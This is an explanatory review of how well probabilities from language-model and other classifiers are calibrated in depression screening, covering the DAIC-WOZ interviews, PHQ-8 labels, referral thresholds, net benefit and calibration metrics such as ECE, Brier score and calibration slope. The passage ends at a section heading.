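# Calibration of language-model classifiers in mental-health screening

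## What does it mean for a screening probability to be calibrated?

A language model can read an interview or a patient's own writing and estimate how likely it is that the person is depressed, often as a probability. Clinics might use such estimates to decide whom to assess more closely. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a probability of 30% are depressed.

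Suppose a model reads the transcript of one woman's interview and reports "82% likely depressed". Nothing about her alone can make that number true or false. Either she is depressed or she isn't, and 82% allows for both. The check needs many people: collect everyone to whom the model gives about 82%, find out by some independent means who is depressed, and count. If about 82 in every 100 are, the model is calibrated at that point. If only 55 are, the number was too high. A fully calibrated model passes the same check at 5%, at 20%, at 50% and everywhere else. In symbols, for every value p:

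P(depressed | reported probability = p) = p

A screening probability for depression is calibrated if it matches the proportion of people who are depressed among everyone who receives it. A classifier can meet this condition without distinguishing between patients. If three in ten people at a clinic are depressed, a classifier that gives every patient there a 30% probability is calibrated. Another calibrated classifier might give one of those patients a different probability, and both numbers can be true because each describes a different group she belongs to.

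### Screening and diagnosis

Screening picks out people who should get a closer look, while diagnosis settles whether a person has the disorder. In psychiatry, diagnosis typically rests on a clinical interview, often a semi-structured one (fixed topics, free follow-up questions), with questionnaires as an aid (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024, *DAIC-WOZ*). More mistakes are acceptable in screening than in diagnosis, provided that a clinician sees the people the tool flags. In *R-GCRED*, Saidi and Almulla (2026) describe a screening system that reads interviews and social-media posts and recommends follow-up. They state that it does not diagnose.

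An output such as "82% likely depressed" could mean an 82% probability of a positive screening result or of a diagnosis, depending on the labels that researchers used to train and check the classifier.

### Three ways to make a classifier from a language model

The simplest way to screen for depression with a language model is to ask it for a diagnosis. In *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*, Patapati (2024) showed OpenAI's GPT-4 four complete interview transcripts, two from participants with depression and two from participants without it. He then told the model to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis and determine whether another patient had depression. GPT-4 answered "depressed" or "not depressed" without giving a probability.

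A researcher can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write one, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, used the second method with 11 openly available models, recording the probability each gave to every possible answer about each of eight symptoms. The results depended heavily on details with no clinical meaning. Reversing the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

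In retrieval-augmented prompting, software searches a store for relevant text or labelled cases and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *SpeechT-RAG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with speech-timing data from other interviewees.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on labelled interviews until it outputs a class probability directly. Burdisso and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, a variant of the language model BERT, because most of their interviews were longer than the 512 word-pieces that standard BERT can process.

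A language model can also simply supply features to a second, smaller model that does the classifying. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) used the language model RoBERTa, unchanged, to convert each of a participant's speaking turns into 1,024 numbers. They averaged these over the interview and trained only a final linear layer, on about 100 interviews. Any probability from such a system comes from the second model. Kang and colleagues also gave depressed participants extra weight in training, a common remedy when only three cases in ten are positive. This weighting tends to push the reported probabilities above the true rates, so an output between 0 and 1 cannot yet be read as a participant's actual chance of being depressed.

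### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a classifier ranks people with the condition above people without it. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a depression screen, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with depression gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

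Imagine 100 people, 30 of them depressed, and two classifiers that sort them into the same four groups in the same order.

| Group (25 people each) | Depressed | Classifier A reports | Classifier B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 (4%) | 4% | 30% |
| Second | 4 (16%) | 16% | 55% |
| Third | 9 (36%) | 36% | 80% |
| Highest | 16 (64%) | 64% | 95% |

The rankings are identical, so both classifiers have the same AUC, about 0.80. A is calibrated, but B's probabilities are far too high throughout and imply that 65 people are depressed when only 30 are. If the clinic refers everyone above 50%, it will send 25 people for assessment using A and miss 14 of the 30 who are depressed. Using B, it will send 75 and miss one. A clinic that wants fewer misses can lower the cut-off for A and use A's probabilities to estimate in advance how many people it would refer unnecessarily. At a cut-off of 30%,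 it would refer 50 people, and A's probabilities correctly imply that 25 of them are depressed.

Real models differ in much the same way. Lin compared Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in their typical set-ups. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive on a questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. The models estimated symptom scores, which were compared with a fixed cut-off, rather than probabilities, but the same problem applies to probabilities. AUC measures only ranking, so it does not show whether every score is too high. Across all 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule that Lin tried, the number of people flagged depended almost entirely on how much the model over-rated symptoms on average.

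A classifier can also be calibrated without discriminating between patients. One that gives everyone 30% is perfectly calibrated in a clinic where 30% are depressed, but it is useless for choosing whom to see first. Because the two properties are separate, one can sometimes repair calibration without changing the ranking. In *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease*, Wu, Zhang and Woodland (2024) passed their classifiers' scores through an order-preserving function, which changed the calibration error but not the AUC.

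### Class probability and confidence

The class probability is the predicted probability that a person has the condition. Confidence is the predicted probability that the classifier's chosen label is correct. Class probabilities of 10% and 90% therefore both correspond to 90% confidence, the first in "not depressed" and the second in "depressed". Wu, Zhang and Woodland define confidence as the probability of the predicted class, and Zhang and colleagues use the larger of the two class probabilities, which is always at least 50%.

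A report of good calibration may be true of a classifier's confidence but not of its class probabilities, because errors in the two classes can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 100 people a 90% probability of depression and another 100 people a 10% probability. It labels the first group depressed and the second not depressed, with 90% confidence in every label. If 80 people in the first group are depressed and nobody in the second is, 180 of the 200 labels are correct. That is 90%, so the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet both class probabilities are ten points too high. For screening, the class probability is normally what matters, since the clinic wants to know how many of the people it refers will need help.

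### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Most of the evidence on interviews comes from one collection. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes its conversations, which were designed to support the diagnosis of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. In the part called DAIC-WOZ, participants talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen who was controlled by a person in another room ("WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz). The *DAIC-WOZ Database*, the official page of the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which made the recordings, lists 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, with an average of 16. The participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area.

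The standard split, also given in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (tuning and interim checks) and 47 for testing. Thirty of the training interviews and 12 of the development interviews are positive. The organisers of the competition that popularised the data originally withheld the test labels, so researchers routinely reported results on the development set, and many published figures are therefore based on 35 people.

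Ellie's operator chose from a fixed set of 191 prompts in response to what the participant said. Burdisso and colleagues trained one Longformer on the participants' words and another on Ellie's words alone. The model trained on Ellie's words did better, with an average F1 score (a summary of false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 against 0.72. Much of the signal came from a late stretch of the interview where Ellie asked about past mental-health problems and followed up if the participant reported any. If a classifier uses both speakers' words, part of its probability may therefore depend on the operator's reactions, which would be missing in a clinic with a different interviewer.

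### What the label measures

Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Its eight items cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and unusual slowness or restlessness. Participants rated each item from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 24. USC ICT's *DAICWOZDepression Documentation AVEC2017* defines the positive label as a score of 10 or more, the usual screening cutoff.

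Published counts of positive cases differ by one. Lin applied the cutoff to the scores and found 57 of 189, or 30.2%. Wu, Zhang and Woodland report 56, and loosely describe these people as "diagnosed as depressed". The difference probably comes from an error Patapati noticed in the distributed files, where interview 409 has a score of 10 but a negative label. Patapati corrected the error, and Kang and colleagues dropped the interview.

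The gap between questionnaire and diagnosis is much larger. The PHQ-8 is a good questionnaire of its kind. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2019) pooled 54 studies in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* and found that its scores correlate at 0.996 with those of the PHQ-9, which adds a question on thoughts of death and self-harm. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany’s adult population 2008–2023* cites figures showing that a PHQ-8 cutoff of 10 correctly classifies 86% of people with major depression and 86% of those without it, judged against semi-structured diagnostic interviews. But most people do not have major depression, so wrongly flagging 14% of those without it produces many false positives. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled 44 studies in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* and found that 24.6%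 of participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, while structured diagnostic interviews found major depression in 12.1%.

A classifier calibrated on DAIC-WOZ predicts the questionnaire result. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes the task as predicting a label derived from screening. So the woman rated "82% likely depressed" has, at best, an 82% chance of scoring 10 or more. Her chance of a diagnosis could be far lower. In a population where 12.1% have major depression, the accuracy figures above imply that about 46% of those who score 10 or more have it, along with about 2% of those who score less. If the interview reveals nothing about the diagnosis beyond the questionnaire result, her 82% becomes about 38%. The interview may well reveal more, which could raise or lower that figure, but the DAIC-WOZ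 depression labels include no clinician's diagnosis to check it against.

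## What harm do miscalibrated probabilities do in screening?

A clinic that receives a probability still has to decide whether to refer the person for assessment. It may miss someone who is depressed or refer someone who isn't. Miscalibrated probabilities lead to worse decisions than calibrated ones would, even if both rank patients in the same order.

### From costs to a referral threshold

Let C_FN be the cost of missing a case (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Take a person whose probability of being depressed is p. If the clinic does not refer her, the expected cost is p × C_FN, the chance that she is a case times the cost of missing one. If it does refer her, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Referral is the cheaper choice when

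(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general formula that also includes the costs of correct decisions, which need not be financial. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. Elkan points out that standard classifiers use this threshold implicitly because they are trained to maximise accuracy. It is a strange default for screening because it treats a missed case of depression as no worse than an unnecessary appointment.

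Few clinicians could quantify the harm of a missed case, so Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, ask how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, in depression screening, a clinic with a long waiting list might accept at most four assessments per case found, which puts its threshold at 25%.

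A clinic that follows the rule exactly can still make the wrong choice if the probability p is miscalibrated.

### One ranking, three sets of probabilities

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are depressed, and everyone belongs to one of three subgroups with true risks of 4%, 12% and 40%. One classifier reports these risks correctly. Two others rank people in the same order but give the wrong probabilities. The overconfident one doubles the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p, which moves probabilities away from 50%, while the underconfident one halves the log-odds, which moves them towards 50%.

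| True risk | People | Cases | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 4% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 12% | 300 | 36 | 12% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% | 45% |

With a threshold of 10%, a clinic using the calibrated probabilities refers the upper two groups, a total of 400 people. It misses 24 cases and makes 324 needless referrals. Counting each missed case as 9 units of harm and each needless referral as 1, the total harm is 540. If the clinic uses the overconfident probabilities, it refers only the top 100 people, misses 60 cases and makes 60 needless referrals, for a total harm of 600. The underconfident probabilities are all above 10%, so the clinic refers everyone, which it could do without a classifier. It misses nobody but makes 900 needless referrals, for a total harm of 900. The AUC is about 0.75 for all three sets of probabilities.

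Overconfidence looks less harmful than underconfidence here, but only because of where the groups' true risks happen to fall relative to the threshold. A wrong decision about a person adds an average loss of (C_FP + C_FN) times the distance between her true risk and the threshold. The overconfident classifier puts 300 people on the wrong side of the threshold, and their true risk of 12% is only two points from it, so the extra loss is 300 × 10 × 0.02 = 60. The underconfident classifier misplaces 600 people whose true risk is six points from the threshold, so the extra loss is 600 × 10 × 0.06 = 360.

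Nearly everyone in a screening population has a risk below 50%, so this kind of overconfidence mostly lowers the predicted risks and underconfidence raises them. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 people are cases, but the overconfident probabilities imply 37 and the underconfident ones imply 228.

The harm from miscalibration also depends on the threshold. In the next table, a needless referral has a fixed weight of 1, and the weight of a missed case varies.

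| Total cost when the clinic uses | Threshold 5% (missed case costs 19) | Threshold 10% (costs 9) | Threshold 25% (costs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | 780 | 540 | 240 |
| Overconfident probabilities | 1,200 | 600 | 240 |
| Underconfident probabilities | 900 | 900 | 396 |
| No classifier, refer everyone | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| No classifier, refer nobody | 1,900 | 900 | 300 |

At a 25% threshold, overconfidence does no harm, because every group stays on the correct side. At a 5% threshold, it makes using the classifier cost the clinic 300 more than referring everyone. Underconfidence does harm at 25%, where it makes using the classifier cost more than referring nobody.

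### Net benefit

Medical statisticians usually express this comparison as net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For N people and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor converts needless referrals into the same unit as cases found. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless referrals cancel out one case found. In the example, using the calibrated probabilities finds 76 cases and makes 324 needless referrals per 1,000 people. The net benefit is 76 − 324/9 = 40 per 1,000 people, or 0.040, which is as good as finding 40 cases with no needless referrals. The net benefit is 0.033 for the overconfident probabilities and zero for the underconfident ones, as it always is for referring nobody.

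A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with separate lines for referring everyone and referring nobody. A classifier is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

To study how miscalibration affects net benefit, Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated groups of 500,000 people in which 1%, 20% or 70% had the condition. They calculated each person's true risk, then distorted the risks without changing their order. Miscalibration lowered net benefit at every threshold except where the distorted risk happened to be correct. The loss was smaller when discrimination was better. Some models became harmful, meaning that referring everyone or nobody would have been better. This happened when a model understated risks at thresholds below the prevalence or overstated them at thresholds above it.

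They also found that risks too close to the average never made a model harmful, but that result applies to risks that are still right on average. Halving the log-odds, as in the example, pulls risks towards 50% rather than the prevalence. When prevalence is low, this overstates risks on average and can make the classifier harmful. The extra weight that Kang and colleagues gave to depressed participants could have the same effect.

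*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that anyone with outcome data can detect such harm with two checks. A classifier beats referring nobody only if the proportion of cases among the people it flags is above the threshold. It beats referring everyone only if the proportion of cases among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold. The overconfident probabilities fail the second check at a threshold of 5%, because 60 of the 900 unflagged people, or 6.7%, are depressed. The underconfident ones fail the first check at 25%, because 76 of the 400 flagged people, or 19%, are depressed. In a small sample, either check can also fail by chance.

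A clinic with one fixed threshold needs a model that is calibrated at that threshold, even if its other probabilities are wrong. According to a theorem in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, when a model's scores rise with true risk, rescaling them can raise its net benefit if and only if the model is miscalibrated at the threshold. If clinics use different thresholds, the model needs to be calibrated at each one.

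The harm also appears in data from real patients. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign. They developed it on 150 Norwegian men and tested it on 315 men in Indiana. The AUC was still 0.77, but the predictions were much too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.53 where 1 is ideal. The model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, but they fitted and tested the correction on the same 315 men, which makes it look better than it would on new patients.

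A higher AUC does not guarantee better decisions either. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, Sunnybrook with an AUC of 0.67 and PCPT with 0.61. Sunnybrook ranked patients better, but Van Calster and Vickers report that it understated risk and was harmful at some thresholds below the prevalence of 41%. PCPT overstated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above the prevalence.

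Decision curves have begun to appear in research on depression interviews. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports a classifier with a higher net benefit than referring everyone or nobody at every threshold shown. The paper also suggests that the model may be especially valuable for catching depression early, because its net benefit was highest at low thresholds. This is weak evidence, because needless referrals count for almost nothing at low thresholds, so nearly any method has a high net benefit there, including referring everyone. It is more useful to measure how far the classifier's net benefit exceeds that of the better default, whether that is referring everyone or nobody.

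### A screening study of college students

Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, show how much the choice of threshold can matter in practice. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rather than a language model, to identify students who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The predictors were questionnaire-type measures such as sleep habits, smartphone dependence, body image and social support. Of 1,096 students at one Chinese university, 102 (9.3%) scored 10 or more.

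Recall (the share of cases that the classifier flags, also called sensitivity) was only 0.176 at the default threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.716 at a threshold of 0.226. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold | Cases flagged, of 102 | Non-cases flagged, of 994 | Cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 37 | 33% |
| 0.226 | 73 | 288 | 20% |

The pattern was similar when Mao and colleagues applied the same model and thresholds to 1,468 students in Shanghai, where recall was 0.318 and 0.791.

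The model's probabilities were too high, even though its recall was only 0.176 at a threshold of 0.5. Mao and colleagues fitted a line relating the model's log-odds to the actual outcomes (intercept −0.891, slope 1.119). By that line, students with a reported probability of 50% had a real risk of about 29%. Correct probabilities would have put even fewer students above 0.5. The model missed most cases because a threshold of 0.5 flags only students who are more likely than not to be depressed, and very few were.

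The miscalibration itself also did harm. If the probabilities were calibrated, 0.5 would be the right threshold for someone who thought a missed case and a needless referral equally bad. Here it gives 84 missed cases and 37 needless referrals, a total of 121 errors, compared with 102 if nobody is flagged. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the weighted error total is 793 at a threshold of 0.5, 549 at 0.226, and 918 if nobody is flagged.

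Mao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.226 to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of non-cases left unflagged). This criterion, the Youden index, ignores the relative harm of missed cases and needless referrals, and in theory it places the threshold where the real risk equals the prevalence. On the fitted line, a reported 22.6% did correspond to a real risk of about 9%. Taken at face value, a 22.6% threshold implies that a missed case is about three times as bad as a needless referral, but a real risk of 9% implies that it is about ten times as bad. A clinic that applied a 10% threshold to the raw probabilities would refer students whose real risk was as low as 3%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model can rank students by risk, but that they have not validated its individual probabilities or any clinical threshold.

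### Low prevalence

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. The share of flagged people who are cases is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the test:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 85% each for the PHQ-9 at the usual cutoff, almost the same as for the PHQ-8. It also cites estimates that major depression affects 8.4% of US adults and about 5% of adults worldwide. Together, these figures give the following results:

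| Prevalence of major depression | Flagged people who have it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 71% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 8.4% (US adults) | 34% |
| 5% (adults worldwide) | 23% |

The lower rows are probably somewhat pessimistic. With a specificity of 85%, 15% of people would score 10 or more even if nobody were depressed. Only 9.5% did in the US survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, so the specificity must be higher in the general population than in the diagnostic studies. False alarms are still common. In *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a general-population study of a shorter questionnaire, only 21% of those above the cutoff had a diagnosis of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

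*Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) gives an official US depression prevalence of 13.1% among people aged 12 and over. That figure counts positive PHQ-9 screens, which can overstate prevalence by a factor of two to three, according to Köse and colleagues.

Probabilities that were correct where cases were common can mislead a clinic that uses them without adjustment where cases are rare, because they will be too high. A low predictive value is not itself a calibration error, since a calibrated classifier would output 23% where the true probability is 23%.

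Suicide is the extreme case because it is so rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In cohort studies of suicide, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. About 0.7% of the people studied died by suicide, so only 6% of those flagged did. For self-harm treated in hospital, 17% of those flagged were true cases. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, even a slightly better algorithm would correctly flag only 1 person for every 1,000 it flagged. Some studies instead compare equal numbers of cases and controls, and there the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that 90% of the people flagged were cases.

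Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Judged by net benefit, their pooled figures for suicide support a narrower conclusion. In those figures, 6% of flagged people and 0.4% of unflagged people are cases, so by Hoessly's two checks an algorithm would do better than treating everyone or treating no one at any threshold between 0.4% and 6%. A follow-up call might justify a threshold that low, but a hospital admission probably would not. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of just 17%. They object that more than half of the people who die by suicide would be classed as low risk and might go without help, and they recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm.

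The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends screening all adults for depression but finds too little evidence to judge screening for suicide risk (*Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, 2023). USPSTF (2026) gives the same advice.

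## How is calibration error measured, and how many patients does it take?

The most common measure of miscalibration in machine learning, by far, is the expected calibration error, or ECE (*How Flawed Is ECE?*, 2024). To calculate it, an analyst sorts people into groups, or bins, with similar predicted probabilities. In each bin she takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate of cases, and then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. For n people, with n_b of them in bin b,

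ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − observed rate in bin b|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 people one of three probabilities of depression.

| Predicted | People | Cases | Observed rate | Gap | Share of people × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 30% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.085, so the predictions are off by 8.5 percentage points on average. ECE does not show whether predictions are too high or too low; here, the lowest is too low and the other two are too high. It is also calculated without the referral threshold, so it does not show whether the errors would change anyone's referral.

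### The Brier score and log loss

Of the 100 people, 22 are cases. A classifier that gave everyone a probability of 22% would have an ECE of 0 but would be useless for deciding whom to assess.

The Brier score distinguishes the two classifiers. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, and lower is better. For the original classifier, each of the four cases given 5% adds 0.95² to the total, each of the 46 non-cases given 5% adds 0.05², and the other patients are scored the same way. The mean is 0.144, compared with 0.172 for the classifier that gives everyone 22%.

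| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30% and 80% | 0.085 | 0.144 | 0.457 | 0.77 |
| 22% for everyone | 0 | 0.172 | 0.527 | 0.50 |
| 8%, 20% and 60% (the observed rates) | 0 | 0.133 | 0.424 | 0.77 |

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan split the Brier score into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus the uncertainty due to prevalence alone. For the original classifier, this is 0.011 − 0.039 + 0.172 = 0.144. The miscalibration penalty is much smaller than the discrimination credit. Because the Brier score combines the two, a classifier can have a good score and still be noticeably miscalibrated.

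The Brier score also depends on prevalence. A classifier that gives everyone the prevalence p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if half the people are cases, 0.21 at the 30% found in DAIC-WOZ, and less than 0.05 at a prevalence of 5%. A score as low as 0.05 may therefore be no better than this constant prediction. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaled version, which is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's score to that of the constant prediction. The original classifier scores 0.16 on this scale, where 0 is no better than the constant prediction and 1 is perfect.

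Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier assigned to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a patient who has depression, a predicted 50% chance of depression adds 0.7 to the sum being averaged, a 0.1% chance adds 6.9, and a 0% chance makes the average infinite. In the Brier score, a single prediction adds at most 1 to the sum.

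Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. ECE is not strictly proper, as the constant prediction shows, and neither is the F1 score, which is standard in research on depression interviews. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities of an ovarian cancer model they had tested on 894 women, all the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and F1 at the recommended 10% threshold got markedly worse.

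*NeuroCon-AutismNet* (Revathy, Karthiga and colleagues, 2026) describes an autism-screening system with good calibration but no discrimination. The system combines brain recordings with a screening dialogue, and was tested entirely on synthetic data. Its ECE was 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.051), but its AUC was 0.503, no better than guessing. One reason is that noise added during training to protect privacy pushed the probabilities towards 0.5. If about half the test cases are positive, such probabilities are nearly right on average but don't separate positive cases from negative ones. Revathy and colleagues warn against taking the low ECE as a sign of clinically useful discrimination.

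### How confidence can hide errors

Many studies calculate ECE from confidence instead of the class probability. In the example, the classifier labels the first group "not depressed" with 95% confidence, and the label is correct for 92% of people. It labels the second group "not depressed" with 70% confidence and is correct for 80%. It labels the third group "depressed" with 80% confidence and is correct for 60%.

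With two bins of 50 people each, the first group fills one bin and the other two groups share the second. Average confidence in the shared bin is 74%, and 36 of its 50 labels (72%) are correct. The gap is only 0.02 because the classifier is underconfident about the 30 people and overconfident about the 20. The confidence ECE is 0.025, less than a third of the original 0.085.

Class probabilities in the same two bins would still give a calibration error of 0.085. Both predictions in the shared bin, 30% and 80%, are too high, so their errors add up. Restating a 30% probability of depression as a 70% probability of no depression reverses the direction of that prediction's error, so the two errors can cancel.

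### Reliability diagrams and bins

A reliability diagram shows where the errors lie by plotting the observed rate against the predicted probability. A calibrated classifier's points fall on the diagonal. In the example, the point for the 5% group is slightly above the diagonal and the other two are below it.

Most classifiers give nearly everyone a different probability, so the analyst has to choose the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, for example into ten-point ranges. Most risks in a screening population are low, so the first bin or two hold most of the people and the others hold only a few each. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of people, but one bin may span 30% to 90%, and errors inside it can cancel. Putting all 100 people in the example into a single bin gives an ECE of 0.055, the difference between the average prediction (27.5%) and the prevalence (22%).

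The choice of bins can change the conclusion. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different diagrams. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (Hua and Zhou, 2026) compared ten ways of training a model to detect cancer in tissue images. Hua and Zhou's own method had the lowest ECE with equal-width bins, but some of the other methods had a lower ECE with equal-count bins.

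Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to determine the bins. Their procedure sorts people by predicted probability and merges neighbours wherever the observed rate falls as the prediction rises, until the rates never decrease. The analyst doesn't have to pick the number of bins, but the method assumes that people with higher predictions really are at higher risk. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to fit a smooth curve to the individual outcomes. They also describe a counterpart to ECE, the integrated calibration index, which averages the distance between each person's prediction and that curve. The index depends on how the analyst smooths the curve, much as ECE depends on the bins.

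Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's points stray from the diagonal by chance. Consistency resampling, which Dimitriadis and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Bröcker and Smith, measures how far. The analyst keeps the predictions, assumes they are right, and simulates an outcome for each person, so that someone given 30% becomes a case in 30% of simulations. She redraws the diagram for each simulated set of outcomes, and the middle 90% of the results form a consistency band around the diagonal. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that if part of the classifier's actual curve lies outside the band, chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

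| Predicted | People | Cases expected in about 90% of samples if calibrated | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0 to 5 | 4 |
| 30% | 30 | 5 to 13 | 6 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 to 19 | 12 |

Only the 80% group falls outside its range, by a small margin. Even a calibrated classifier would have at least one of the three groups out of range about one time in seven, so these 100 people provide fairly weak evidence of miscalibration.

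A model can also stay inside the band and still be poorly calibrated, because the band is very wide in a small sample. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected cases across bins, can likewise miss serious errors in small studies. It can also flag trivial errors in very large ones, and its p-value gives neither the size nor the direction of the error. Revathy and colleagues take a non-significant result (p = 0.45) as a sign of good calibration, but Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated.

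### Calibration intercept and slope

An analyst can avoid bins by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds:

log-odds of being a case = a + b × predicted log-odds

A calibrated classifier has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too close together if it is above 1. Analysts usually check whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall by fixing the slope at 1 and estimating the intercept separately. A negative intercept then means that the risks are too high. In the example, the intercept is −0.49 and the slope is 0.67, so the risks are too high overall and too extreme. A simpler check of the overall level is the ratio of observed to expected cases, here 22/27.5 = 0.80.

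If the analyst fits the slope and intercept together, the intercept is instead the corrected log-odds for someone whose predicted probability was 50%. Mao and colleagues found this kind of intercept for their student model.

Measuring calibration takes both the slope and the intercept. The ovarian cancer model that Van Calster and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.91, and its slope was 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right. But its intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

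In the oral cancer study, Hua and Zhou's method had a nearly perfect slope of 0.99 and an ECE of 0.120, while a rival had a slope of only 0.64 but a lower ECE of 0.090. The intercepts can explain this, because ECE reflects errors in the overall level of predicted risk and the slope does not. Both methods understated the risk of cancer, and Hua and Zhou's did so by more, with an intercept of 1.04 compared with 0.50 for the rival. Hua and Zhou instead attribute the result to the rival's flatter, less confident scores, but a slope of 0.64 means that those scores were too extreme. The two Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.120 and 0.122.

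The intercept and slope describe a straight line, so they can miss curved patterns of error. A classifier whose predictions are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends may still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the main tool and the summary numbers as supplements.

### Smooth ECE

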